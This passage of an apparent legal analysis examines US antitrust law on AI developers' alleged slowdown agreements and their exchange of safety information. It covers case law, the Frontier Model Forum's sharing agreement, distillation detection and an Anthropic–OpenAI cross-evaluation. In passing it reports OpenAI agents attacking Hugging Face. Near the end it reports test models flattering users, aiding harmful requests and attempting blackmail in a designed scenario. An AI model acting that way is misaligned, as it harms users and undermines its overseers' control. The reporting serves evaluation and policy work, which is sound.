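The White House Accord of September 2026 comes closest of these to an agreement in the legal sense, because competing companies signed the same document. According to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A voluntary accord can still be an agreement under antitrust law, since cartels are also voluntary and no court would enforce their terms. Each signatory could argue, however, that it made its promise only to the government and not to its rivals.

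If a court did find an agreement among the companies, the White House's involvement would not automatically excuse them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) the Supreme Court refused to let oil companies rely on the tacit approval of government officials. But the Accord's subject matter is much less risky than prices or output, so the court would probably uphold the agreement as reasonable. That could change if the signatories met without the government and used the Accord to decide when each would release a model.

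### The subscribers' class action

Paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the September 2026 class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They are users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI development together, and that they did so mostly on 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay and the replies. The plaintiffs trace the agreement's beginnings to the July letter, whose signatories acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say the harm falls on subscribers, who will get less for their money if the models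 improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to one company slowing down for safety, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

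This account of Section 1 is accurate, because the law leaves each company free to delay a model on its own judgment. The defendants' main defence against any evidence of a slowdown is therefore to show that each company had its own reasons.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration. Arbitration clauses in consumer contracts often require each customer to bring a claim alone, which few people would do over a monthly subscription. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed the move on 27 October. The judge has since refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November. That ruling does not decide whether the companies in the case agreed to anything.

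### Did the four companies agree?

The plaintiffs can offer more than the *Twombly* customers could. Under appeals court precedent in California, a conspiracy complaint should specify who did what, with whom, where and when, and these plaintiffs can identify the speakers, a date and the published words. They could argue that the essay was an offer and the replies were acceptances. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found it enough for a conspiracy that companies knew of an invitation to act together and then took part in the plan.

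The July letter also helps them, though its signatories probably didn't intend it to. If a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers, a slowdown by all four at once is hard to explain without some mutual assurance. Courts tend to give this plus factor the most weight, and here the evidence for it would come partly from what the companies' own senior staff wrote.

An airline case offers some support too. Passengers sued four large US carriers in 2015, alleging that the airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats, and relied heavily on executives' public praise for "capacity discipline". In 2016, a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed. But the passengers could also point to what the airlines had done with their schedules.

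The AI plaintiffs have much less evidence of conduct. They sued six days after the essay, when a coordinated slowdown would barely have had time to begin. The public statements also leave out terms such an agreement would need, such as how large the slowdown would be, how long it would last and how anyone would verify it. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that the other three leaders endorsed "variations" of the proposal, so they may not all have accepted the same plan.

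The defendants also have independent explanations. Holland & Knight recount that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A company that has lost control of its own software has enough reason to pause training, whatever its rivals say. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he thought the conversations about pacing were still to come. The plaintiffs can reply that the request shows he knew the legal risk. They can also point to Altman's answer that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning work, although he was talking about giving the public confidence in safety and did not mention a slowdown.

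Public statements have failed to prove an agreement even when competitors then acted alike. In 2008 the head of AirTran told investment analysts that his airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held off because Delta had not done so. Delta introduced a fee within two weeks, and AirTran followed. Passengers sued, and after years of litigation the courts ruled for the airlines because the evidence did not rule out that each had decided independently.

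The public record contains little evidence of an agreement to slow down. There is better evidence of a mutual commitment to let in outside evaluators, which is a different and much less harmful agreement. The plaintiffs could argue that letting in evaluators was the first step of Amodei's pacing plan, and that a company that took this step joined the whole plan. A judge might accept this at the pleading stage, but the case would be far stronger with private messages between the companies, or matching delays that no company can explain by reasons of its own.

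### Did subscribers suffer an antitrust injury?

A private plaintiff must also show antitrust injury, which *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977) defined as the type of harm the antitrust laws exist to prevent. A customer who pays more because sellers colluded has suffered this injury. One who pays the same price for a worse product has a similar claim, and these subscribers allege that harm. They also bought directly from the defendants, so they avoid the federal rule that usually bars damages claims by indirect buyers.

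The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that the harm has happened. Suppose that an agreed slowdown made a $20 subscription worth $1 a month less. Each subscriber would have lost about 20 cents over the six days before the suit. Over a full year, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million, before damages are tripled. These figures are invented, and a real estimate would have to establish which features subscribers would have received without the slowdown, when, and what they would have been worth. The defendants could also argue that some models would have come out late anyway because they were not safe to release.

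A claim for a court order is easier to support on this point because the Clayton Act requires only a threat of loss. Subscribers who cannot yet prove damages could still ask a judge to stop an agreement before it takes effect, if they can first show that the agreement exists.

Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that, in another case brought by ChatGPT users, a California federal judge recently dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration. The users alleged that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. That dispute concerned a supply contract, so it gives little guidance on an alleged agreement among rivals.

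### The agreement in the running case

The five parties in the running case have an agreement as soon as they accept common terms for exchanging test results and threat reports. Section 1 therefore applies to the exchange, and the parties gain nothing by denying the agreement. But agreeing to share information does not mean they have agreed to act alike, so a plaintiff who alleged an agreement on release dates would need separate evidence of it.

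Suppose A reports a method that thieves are using to copy models. B finds that its next model is vulnerable and delays the release for two weeks to fix the flaw, while C finds no such flaw and releases on time. B and C have responded differently to the same report, as one would expect if they decided separately. Now suppose that C, still without the flaw, also delays its release for two weeks, and does so the day after one of its managers telephoned B. A plaintiff could then point to parallel conduct, a delay that lost C sales for no evident reason, and a private conversation just before it.

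### Keeping decisions independent

A developer's best protection is a record of its reasons, made at the time of the decision. In the example, B should have an engineer's note describing the flaw and a decision that refers to the note. A memo that lawyers write after a complaint arrives is much weaker evidence.

| Practice | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Each developer writes down its own reasons for a release decision when it makes the decision | The reasons include a rival's unpublished plans, or someone added them later |
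| The group circulates an agenda beforehand and keeps minutes | Talk turns to prices or release dates, or carries on over dinner without notes |
| An antitrust lawyer attends and can stop the discussion | Members arrange calls without the lawyer, or carry on after an objection |
| The people who attend do not set prices or release dates | The manager who sets the release date asks what the others said |
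| Public statements describe the company's own decisions | Rivals see the draft, or the company promises restraint only if they show it too |

These practices do not make an unlawful agreement lawful. A lawyer who sits through a discussion of release dates without objecting gives the participants no protection and becomes another witness to it. Companies that use shared pricing software face a similar problem. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* summarises a Paul Weiss analysis that recommends keeping a working process for independent decisions but warns that no single safeguard guarantees compliance.

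If someone at a meeting proposes a common delay, a representative who keeps quiet may later appear to have accepted it. She should object, leave, make sure the minutes record both and tell her company's lawyer the same day. The company should then tell the other participants in writing that it rejects the proposal and will decide for itself.

If an investigation suggests that the company joined a cartel, it has reason to act quickly. Under the DOJ's leniency policy, the first company to report a criminal cartel can avoid prosecution, and a "marker" holds that company's place in line while it gathers the facts. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the DOJ's Antitrust Division, has urged companies to ask for a marker before finishing an internal investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

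## How US law judges exchanges of information between competitors

Section 1 applies to the exchange in the running case, so the developers' lawyer must next decide whether the exchange restrains competition unreasonably. US law does not generally forbid competitors to share information, but an exchange can expose them to liability in two ways, and a defence against one may not work against the other.

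### Proof of collusion, or a restraint in itself

An exchange can be evidence that competitors fixed prices. Suppose three hotels email each other their planned room rates every Friday and charge nearly identical rates on Monday. A plaintiff would argue that the hotels used the emails to agree on their rates. The violation would be the price agreement, which is illegal per se, and the emails would only help to prove it.

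The exchange can also violate Section 1 by itself, even if the hotels never agreed on a rate, because they agreed to swap the information and that agreement may weaken competition. Courts judge the exchange under the rule of reason.

An invented example shows how this harm can arise. Two firms each sell 100 boxes a week at $10. A box costs $8 to make, so each firm earns $200 a week. If one firm cuts its price to $9.50 and takes all the other's customers, it sells 200 boxes and earns $300. Once the other firm matches the cut, the first goes back to selling 100 boxes and earns $150. The cut is worth making if it stays secret for six months, but not if the competitor learns of it and matches it the same afternoon. If the two firms report every price to each other, neither has much reason to charge less.

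### From hardwood prices to oil company salaries

The Supreme Court first condemned an information exchange in *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921). In that case, 365 hardwood producers, who made about a third of national output, reported their sales, shipments, stocks and prices to a trade association, which sent the details back to all of them. The association also asked for estimates of future production, and its statistician repeatedly warned members against overproduction. Members met regularly to discuss the reports, and prices rose steeply in 1919. The Court held the plan illegal because it found that members used it to restrict output and raise prices. Justice Holmes dissented, writing that the Sherman Act "did not set itself against knowledge".

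Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the Court allowed 22 makers of wooden flooring, with about 70% of national output, to exchange information. Their association circulated average costs, freight rates and figures on stocks and past sales. By then it had stopped identifying individual companies in the figures, which it also gave to the government and to trade journals that most buyers read. The members did not discuss future prices at their meetings, and they usually charged less than non-members. The government had not proved an agreement on prices or output, and the Court saw no harm in competitors being well informed about past business.

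In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), competitors exchanged prices on request rather than through an association or regular reports. Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes supplied about 90% of the boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States. When one wanted to know what a competitor had last charged or quoted a particular customer, it asked, and the competitor usually answered because it expected the same favour later. The boxes were nearly identical, so the makers competed mainly on price, and lower prices did not lead customers to buy many more boxes. The Court held the exchange illegal without finding any agreement on what to charge. Box prices had been falling gradually, but the Court concluded that the exchange had kept them from falling as they otherwise might have.

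In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court made clear that *Container* was not a near-total ban on sharing prices, although some lawyers read it that way. *Gypsum* was a criminal case about plasterboard, a market in which eight companies made about 94% of national sales. The makers had telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering particular customers. They argued they needed the calls to comply with another law, which restricts price discrimination but lets a seller match a competitor's offer. The Court rejected that argument but still refused to restore the convictions, because the trial judge had told jurors they could convict on the effect of the calls alone, whatever the companies had intended.

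Courts still use the test from a footnote in *Gypsum*. The Supreme Court wrote there that exchanging prices or other information is not illegal per se, and that the most important considerations are "the structure of the industry involved and the nature of the information exchanged". It added that exchanges of current prices have the greatest potential for harm.

The same test applies to employers, who compete for workers much as sellers compete for customers. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies that made up 80 to 90% of their industry, according to Quimbee's *Todd v. Exxon Corporation*. The companies gave detailed data on the current and future pay of managers, professionals and technical staff to a consulting firm, Towers Perrin, which compiled the data and sent it back. To compare different jobs, the companies measured each one against a job at Chevron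 and adjusted by a percentage, according to LexPlug's *Todd v. Exxon Corp*.

A trial judge dismissed the suit, but an appeals court reinstated it in *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001). Judge Sotomayor, who later joined the Supreme Court, held that Todd had adequately alleged "an unlawful information exchange" and did not need to allege that the companies had also fixed salaries. She gave weight to the survey's secrecy. PLANSPONSOR's *Salary Data Practices Fuel Antitrust Lawsuit* reports that employees could have used the figures to seek better pay, but the companies did not disclose them to the public or to the staff concerned. The ruling allowed Todd to continue her case and did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

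### The factors that courts weigh

These cases turn on the same few facts. The last column of the table applies them to developers A, B and C.

| Factor | Riskier | Safer | The running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market structure | A few firms sell similar products | Many firms sell varied products | Three developers hold 85% of the market |
| Age of the data | Current prices, as in *Container* | Past sales, as in *Maple Flooring* | Threat reports are useful only while they are fresh |
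| Specificity | The data identify a company, customer or deal | Averages hide each contributor | A useful report describes one attack exactly |
| Public access | Only competitors see the data | Buyers or workers see them too | The reports are confidential |
| Present or future conduct | The data reveal plans, as in *American Column* | The data describe finished business | Test results may reveal an unreleased model |

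No single factor decides a case. The flooring makers won despite having twice the market share of the hardwood producers, because their data were older and less specific and they also shared the data with buyers.

Market structure is unfavourable in the running case. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. A, B and C alone come to 1,600 + 900 + 225 = 2,725, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the government's 2023 merger guidelines. The other four factors look nearly as unfavourable, but courts developed them mostly for information about prices, pay and output, and they work differently for safety data.

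### The 1996 safety zone and its withdrawal

For years, many companies did not have to weigh these factors for themselves. In 1993 the DOJ and the FTC described exchanges among health-care providers that they would not normally challenge, and in 1996 they expanded the list. An exchange of price or cost data fell inside this "safety zone" if it met the following conditions, which ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* sets out:

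- A third party managed the collection.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five participants contributed to each statistic, and none supplied more than 25% of its weight.
- No participant could work out another's data from the result.

Companies in many other industries designed their surveys around these numbers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, says they treated the zone as generally applicable.

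The running case fails two numerical conditions. First, it has three contributors, and the zone required five. Second, if the evaluator weights its statistics by market share, A supplies 40/85 of each one, or 47%, and even B's 35% is over the limit. Adding members would not fix this, because A would still supply 40% if every firm in the market joined. Equal weights would help only with more members, since three contributors would supply 33% each and five would supply 20% each. A threat report that describes last week's attack exactly would also fall outside the zone, which required statistics based on data at least three months old.

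An exchange outside the zone could still be legal, but the companies had to defend it on its facts, without any assurance from the agencies. The zone did not bind private plaintiffs, who could challenge an exchange inside it.

The DOJ withdrew the safety zone policy in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July. A senior DOJ official, Doha Mekki, argued at the time that modern algorithms could make useful predictions from data that the zone treated as old and aggregated. ITIF replies that no legal or economic development justified the withdrawal, and it wants the agencies to restore the zone as a baseline. Mekki's point is serious for prices, since software can combine many old averages into a good estimate of a competitor's current prices, but it gives less reason to withdraw all guidance. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* objects that companies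 now have no guidance, because the agencies also withdrew their broader 2000 guidelines on collaboration.

The withdrawal made little difference to A, B and C, because they would never have qualified. It did remove a template they could have adapted, though a lawyer can still use its precautions as good practice.

### Pricing software and pooled data

Most of the recent law comes from disputes over software that recommends prices to competitors. Two appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about the same program, Rainmaker, which the company Cendyn supplies to casino hotels.

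In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests sued Las Vegas hotels that used Cendyn's software. They first claimed that the hotels had conspired with one another. A trial judge dismissed that claim, partly because the guests had not plausibly alleged that confidential information passed between the hotels through the software. On appeal, the guests dropped the claim and argued only that each hotel's separate contract with Cendyn had helped to raise prices.

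The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Nevada and other western states, rejected this argument for two reasons, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). First, each hotel had the same incentive to charge the most profitable price whether or not its competitors used Rainmaker. Second, the contracts covered the supply of software and left each hotel free to set its own rates. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

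The plaintiffs in Atlantic City made a more detailed claim about the data. They alleged that each casino hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its current, non-public prices and occupancy, that the software combined these with the same data from competitors, and that every hotel knew this. The hotels allegedly accepted the software's recommended rates 90% of the time. Between 2017 and 2019, their occupancy fell 8% while their room revenue rose about 22%. A casino hotel would normally cut its rates to fill empty rooms, because guests also gamble.

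A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, reinstated it in July 2026. Its opinion, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), treats the alleged exchange as evidence of a price-fixing agreement, the first of the two roles. Quoting *Todd*, the court called an information exchange "a facilitating practice" that can support an inference of price fixing. It did not require the guests to explain how the algorithm worked, because they could hardly know that before seeing Cendyn's documents.

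The court also rejected two defences that members of a safety exchange might want to use. The first was that the hotels had installed the software at different times over fourteen years. The judges looked at how all the hotels used it during the period in dispute, so joining an exchange years after the others would not by itself protect a developer. The second was that the hotels could override the recommended rates. The court replied that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they sometimes depart from the agreement. The guests must still prove their allegations.

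*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict between the Third and Ninth Circuits that the Supreme Court might take up. The conflict is narrower than the results suggest, because the courts ruled on different kinds of claims. The Ninth Circuit ruled on the separate contracts between each hotel and its supplier, since the Las Vegas guests had abandoned their claim of a conspiracy among the hotels. The Third Circuit ruled on a claim of conspiracy among hotels.

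Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus in these cases that a claim can survive dismissal if competitors allegedly contributed non-public, sensitive data to a pool that the software used to recommend prices. Under that consensus, courts will dismiss a claim that the users agreed among themselves if the plaintiffs cannot allege such pooling. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) goes further and describes pooling as the bright line that decided both appeals. That description fits the Third Circuit's opinion better than the Ninth's, which relied mainly on the hotels' incentives and their freedom to set prices.

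Courts also consider how often users follow the software's advice, but they have not settled how much this matters. In a private case against RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents to landlords, a trial judge declined in 2023 to apply the per se rule. ITIF attributes this to evidence that landlords rejected up to 10 to 20% of the recommendations. The Third Circuit treated a similar rate, 90% acceptance, as a sign of agreement. The decisions are compatible, since the RealPage judge let the case continue under the rule of reason, but neither court set a percentage below which users are safe.

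The DOJ's case against RealPage ended in a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage agreed that its software would stop using competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. It may still train its models on such data, but only if the data is at least twelve months old, four times the age the 1996 safety zone required. RealPage also accepted a monitor and agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In the private litigation, a group of landlords agreed to pay renters more than $141 million.

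These terms bind only RealPage, but they indicate what the DOJ will tolerate. By that standard, an evaluator that studies last year's test results to design better tests is in a stronger legal position than one that uses this week's results to advise each developer on what to do next.

### The Agri Stats settlement

Agri Stats is a data company that took prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems and sent them back to the processors in great detail. The DOJ's 2023 suit against the company was a modern test of the second role, because the DOJ sued over the exchange itself and did not have to prove that the processors had fixed prices.

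Agri Stats asked the judge to end the case before trial, but the judge refused. The company had argued that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, and that the Agri Stats reports resembled ordinary benchmarking, in which companies compare their performance with an industry average. A trial in May 2026 would have been the first in decades in a federal enforcement case focused on information exchange, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The parties settled instead, so the court never weighed the evidence at trial.

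Under the settlement, which needed court approval, Agri Stats would stop supplying sales reports and non-public prices. It would also stop reporting production, cost and labour data for individual companies or plants, the Justice Department announced. Some reports would have to combine data from at least three processors, and a monitor would oversee the company for up to seven years, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026). DTN's *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs obtained similar changes but no money from Agri Stats in their own settlements that spring.

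The three-contributor minimum is lower than the old safety zone's minimum of five, but it is of limited help to A, B and C because it is one term in a negotiated package that also includes a monitor and limits on recent data. It is also weak protection in a small group. If the evaluator publishes the total of three companies' figures, B can subtract its own and learn the sum for A and C. If A's figure is already public, B can then work out C's exactly.

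The most important change is that the settlement would let any interested buyer in the United States purchase most of Agri Stats' reports, which the company had refused to sell to restaurants and grocery stores. A subsidiary could continue much as before because its price reports were less detailed and already available to everyone. The flooring makers won in 1925 for much the same reason. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, called it "a significant red flag" when companies share with close competitors what they consider too sensitive for the wider market.

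### Where safety data differ from prices

Taken literally, Assefi's warning would rule out most threat reports. A developer that finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack will tell other developers before it tells the public, because publishing the method would help attackers. Competitors rarely have such a good reason to share price data in secret. A court should accept the security reason if it is genuine, and the group can strengthen its case by publishing a report once every affected developer has fixed the flaw.

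Price data become safer to share under antitrust law as they get older and less specific, and companies can still use them for benchmarking. But a threat report that is old and vague is useless to the people who need it. For example, an engineer can't fix a model knowing only that attackers found an average of four flaws per developer last quarter.

The main difference between sharing prices and sharing information about flaws is what the recipient does with it. A seller who learns a competitor's price can stop undercutting it, so customers pay more, while a developer who learns of a flaw can fix it and give customers a better product. American Action Forum, a think tank, writes that sharing non-economic data is unlikely to raise competitive concerns. That is a sensible starting point, but it is the think tank's opinion, and no court has applied the *Gypsum* test to AI safety data.

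Safety data can still weaken competition, because developers also compete on safety. Suppose A's model blocks 75% of attempts at misuse, and A plans to spend $20 million to raise that to 90% because it fears that C is ahead. If the exchange shows that C blocks only 70%, A may save the money. In the same way, the box maker had less reason to cut its price. A report of a particular flaw creates much less of this risk than a league table of every developer's scores.

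Advice that accompanies shared information creates another risk. The hardwood association's statistician told members not to overproduce, and a Cendyn executive allegedly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". People who work on AI safety often use the same phrase for developers cutting corners to release models sooner. If an evaluator circulated test results with a note urging everyone to avoid a race, a plaintiff could easily compare the note to these two cases, even if the evaluator's motives were entirely different.

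If someone sued A, B and C over the exchange itself, the court would follow the order of proof that the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff would first have to show substantial harm to competition. The developers would then explain how the exchange benefits customers, for example by making models harder to hijack. The plaintiff could still win by showing that the developers could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition, for example by removing A's name or release schedule from its report if the report would have been just as useful without them.

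An exchange limited to methods of attack would probably pass this legal test, despite the three developers' 85% share. The plaintiff would struggle at the first step, because knowing how a thief copies models does not help B set a price or choose a release date. An exchange of test results is less certain to pass. If the results show that A's unreleased model has one safety test left, B and C learn roughly when A will launch.

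## Sorting safety information by competitive risk

A, B and C can remove much of the legal risk from their exchange by sorting the information before they send it. The main danger is competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts that would help rivals align their conduct, such as prices, costs, output plans or release dates. One safety report may describe only an attack technique, while another may reveal the month a developer plans to launch its next model. The lawyer therefore has to ask what a competitor's product manager could work out from each item.

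### A working classification

The table below rates the main types of AI safety information by competitive risk, using the factors that courts weigh. The ratings are judgments, not settled law. According to Just Security, the DOJ and the FTC had issued no guidance on collaboration over AI security risks as of August 2026.

| Information | What a rival could infer | How to reduce it | Risk before precautions |
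|---|---|---|---|
| Attack indicators and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | Which safeguards are weak, but little about prices or plans | Remove customers' names and details of unreleased models; send to security staff only | Low |
| Signs of model theft or distillation | Who the sender's customers are and how heavily they use its models | Report only suspect accounts; hash the prompts; give ranges instead of exact volumes | Low to medium |
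| Incident reports | An unannounced product, or a delay while the sender repairs a fault | Describe the cause and the fix; leave out schedules and customers | Low to medium |
| Methods of testing for dangerous capabilities | What the sender expects its next model to be able to do | Send the method without scores; publish it where that is safe | Low |
| Test results on released models | Little that the rival could not measure for itself | Publish the results | Low |
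| Test results on unreleased models | How capable the next model is and how close it is to launch | Send the test alone; hold the scores until release; remove names and dates | High |
| Safety techniques that also improve the product | How to match a feature that wins customers, or what it costs to run | Share the finding without code or costs, or publish the technique | Medium to high |
| Training compute, schedules and release dates | The size, cost and timing of the next model | Keep them out of the exchange | Very high |

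Sharing a test score can be harmless if the model is already on sale but revealing if it is not. If B learns that A's public model fails 12% of misuse tests, B has saved itself the work of running them. If A has not announced the model, B also learns from that figure that the model exists and is far enough along to test. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points to a similar distinction in the RealPage case, where the problem was data that competing landlords could not see, such as signed lease prices, discounts and occupancy forecasts, rather than the asking rents on apartment websites.

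Safety techniques are harder to classify because many of them also make a model more useful. Hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as if they were true, is a safety problem that also drives customers away. When OpenAI (2025) tested two of Anthropic's models for hallucination, the models avoided many false answers by refusing as many as 70% of the questions, which made them less useful. A developer that could reduce false answers without so many refusals would have a better product. If it shared the method with all its competitors, every developer's customers might benefit at once, but developers would have less reason to fund such research in the future.

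A competitor can easily turn technical figures on computing capacity into business intelligence. Suppose developer A mentions that it is training a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and that chips rent for $2 an hour. Developer B can multiply these numbers to get 216 million chip-hours and a cost of about $432 million. If A usually launches a model four months after training ends, B can also estimate the launch date. A safety team seldom needs such figures from another developer. If they matter for public safety, the developer can give them to a government body.

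### What each precaution costs

Delay works for test scores, which are still useful to researchers after a model has launched. Most attack indicators lose their value if they are delayed, because an attacker may abandon its internet addresses within days. Aggregation, or combining several companies' data into one figure, works for statistics on how often misuse occurs, though it hides little when only three companies contribute. It doesn't work for jailbreaks, because engineers have to see the actual prompt.

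Redaction is often the best choice for safety reports. The method of an attack and the date of a product launch usually appear in different sentences, so an editor can delete the date and keep the method. Redacting the sensitive numbers from a price survey would remove the information the survey was meant to provide.

When the detail can't be removed, the sender can limit who reads it. A security engineer needs to see the prompt that defeats a safeguard, but the manager who sets prices does not. This works better at a large company than at a start-up, where the same person may do both jobs.

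### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways to share information about AI risks. Its staff later worked for a year with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could exchange. By March 2025 all the members had signed a voluntary agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The companies taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

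The agreement covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the material used to train a model.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share who is behind an attempt and how they went about it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

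The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, evaluating models and improving safeguards. These limits should help in an antitrust case because they don't permit a company to use a rival's report to set prices or plan a launch.

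However, limits on use are hard to enforce. An engineer who fixes a flaw with the help of a competitor's report cannot forget the report when she starts work on the next product. One permitted use, informing members' own safety training, is also close to ordinary product development. For example, a member could generate synthetic training data that closes a known gap.

The first two categories mostly match the lower-risk rows of the table. The third is less certain, because a capability of concern might appear in a public model or in one that is months from release. Neither the announcement nor the 2026 brief distinguishes between these cases, and the announcement even refers to sharing "capability advances". A cautious member would add its own rule requiring a lawyer's approval before anything about an unreleased model is shared outside the company.

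By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The Forum says its legal and technical systems ensure antitrust compliance, but outsiders have little information to check this. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details of the sharing mechanism were public, although the 2026 brief has since added the list of permitted uses.

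Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Admitting them would weaken any complaint that the largest companies keep security information from smaller competitors, but more competitors would then read each report.

The Forum's brief distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority after a defined event. A confidential report to an authority gives competitors no information, so it raises far less antitrust concern. The brief recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and other events too minor for a formal report. After a serious incident, a developer could give the authority a full account, including dates and customers, and tell its competitors only the cause and the fix.

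### Sharing clues about distillation

Just Security reports that early in 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed large campaigns by Chinese companies to copy their models by distillation. In April, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three were sharing clues through the Forum. According to ICLE's summary of the Bloomberg report, the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share and said clearer rules would let them do more.

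Developers need each other's data to detect copying that is spread across their services. In a hypothetical case, a copier wants three million answers, so it opens 500 accounts at each of developers A, B and C and sends 2,000 queries through each account. To any one developer, the accounts look like ordinary business customers. When the three compare network origins, they find the same few machines behind all 1,500 accounts.

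The companies can compare clues without exposing all their customers. A hash function turns text into a short code that is hard to reverse. If A sends B the codes of suspicious prompts, B can hash the prompts it has received and look for matches, so it recognises only prompts it already holds. But changing one letter of a prompt produces a different code, and anyone who has the code for an email address can identify the address by hashing likely ones until one matches.

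The Forum's members have some legal reason to discuss only how to identify distillation, not how to counter it. If A warns B about an account, B can look at its own evidence and decide whether to close the account. If A, B and C agree to close it, they are jointly refusing to serve a customer, which lawyers call a group boycott. An innocent business that lost access to 85% of the market in one day would have a strong reason to sue. The developers would be safer if each decided separately under its own terms of service, even if all three made the same decision.

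In written testimony in June, Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, asked lawmakers for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". He also recommended that companies share a small amount of useful information instead of a large volume. This is also good antitrust advice, because a plaintiff could use any unnecessary detail against the companies.

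Meserole has also testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation has helped to shrink the lead to 4 to 6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller change when it compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It put the gap in cyber abilities at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. These figures support the claim that the gap is shrinking, but they do not show how much of the change is due to distillation.

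### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in the summer of 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's public API, the paid service that gives outside programmers access to a model. Each also relaxed some filters around its own models that would have interrupted the tests.

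Anthropic mainly tested the models in difficult invented situations. A program built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with them, and Claude scored the results. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 had some tendency to flatter users. In one scenario designed to elicit blackmail, o3 attempted it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

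OpenAI tested four things:

- **Conflicting instructions:** The Claude models did best when a user tried to override the instructions that a developer had set.
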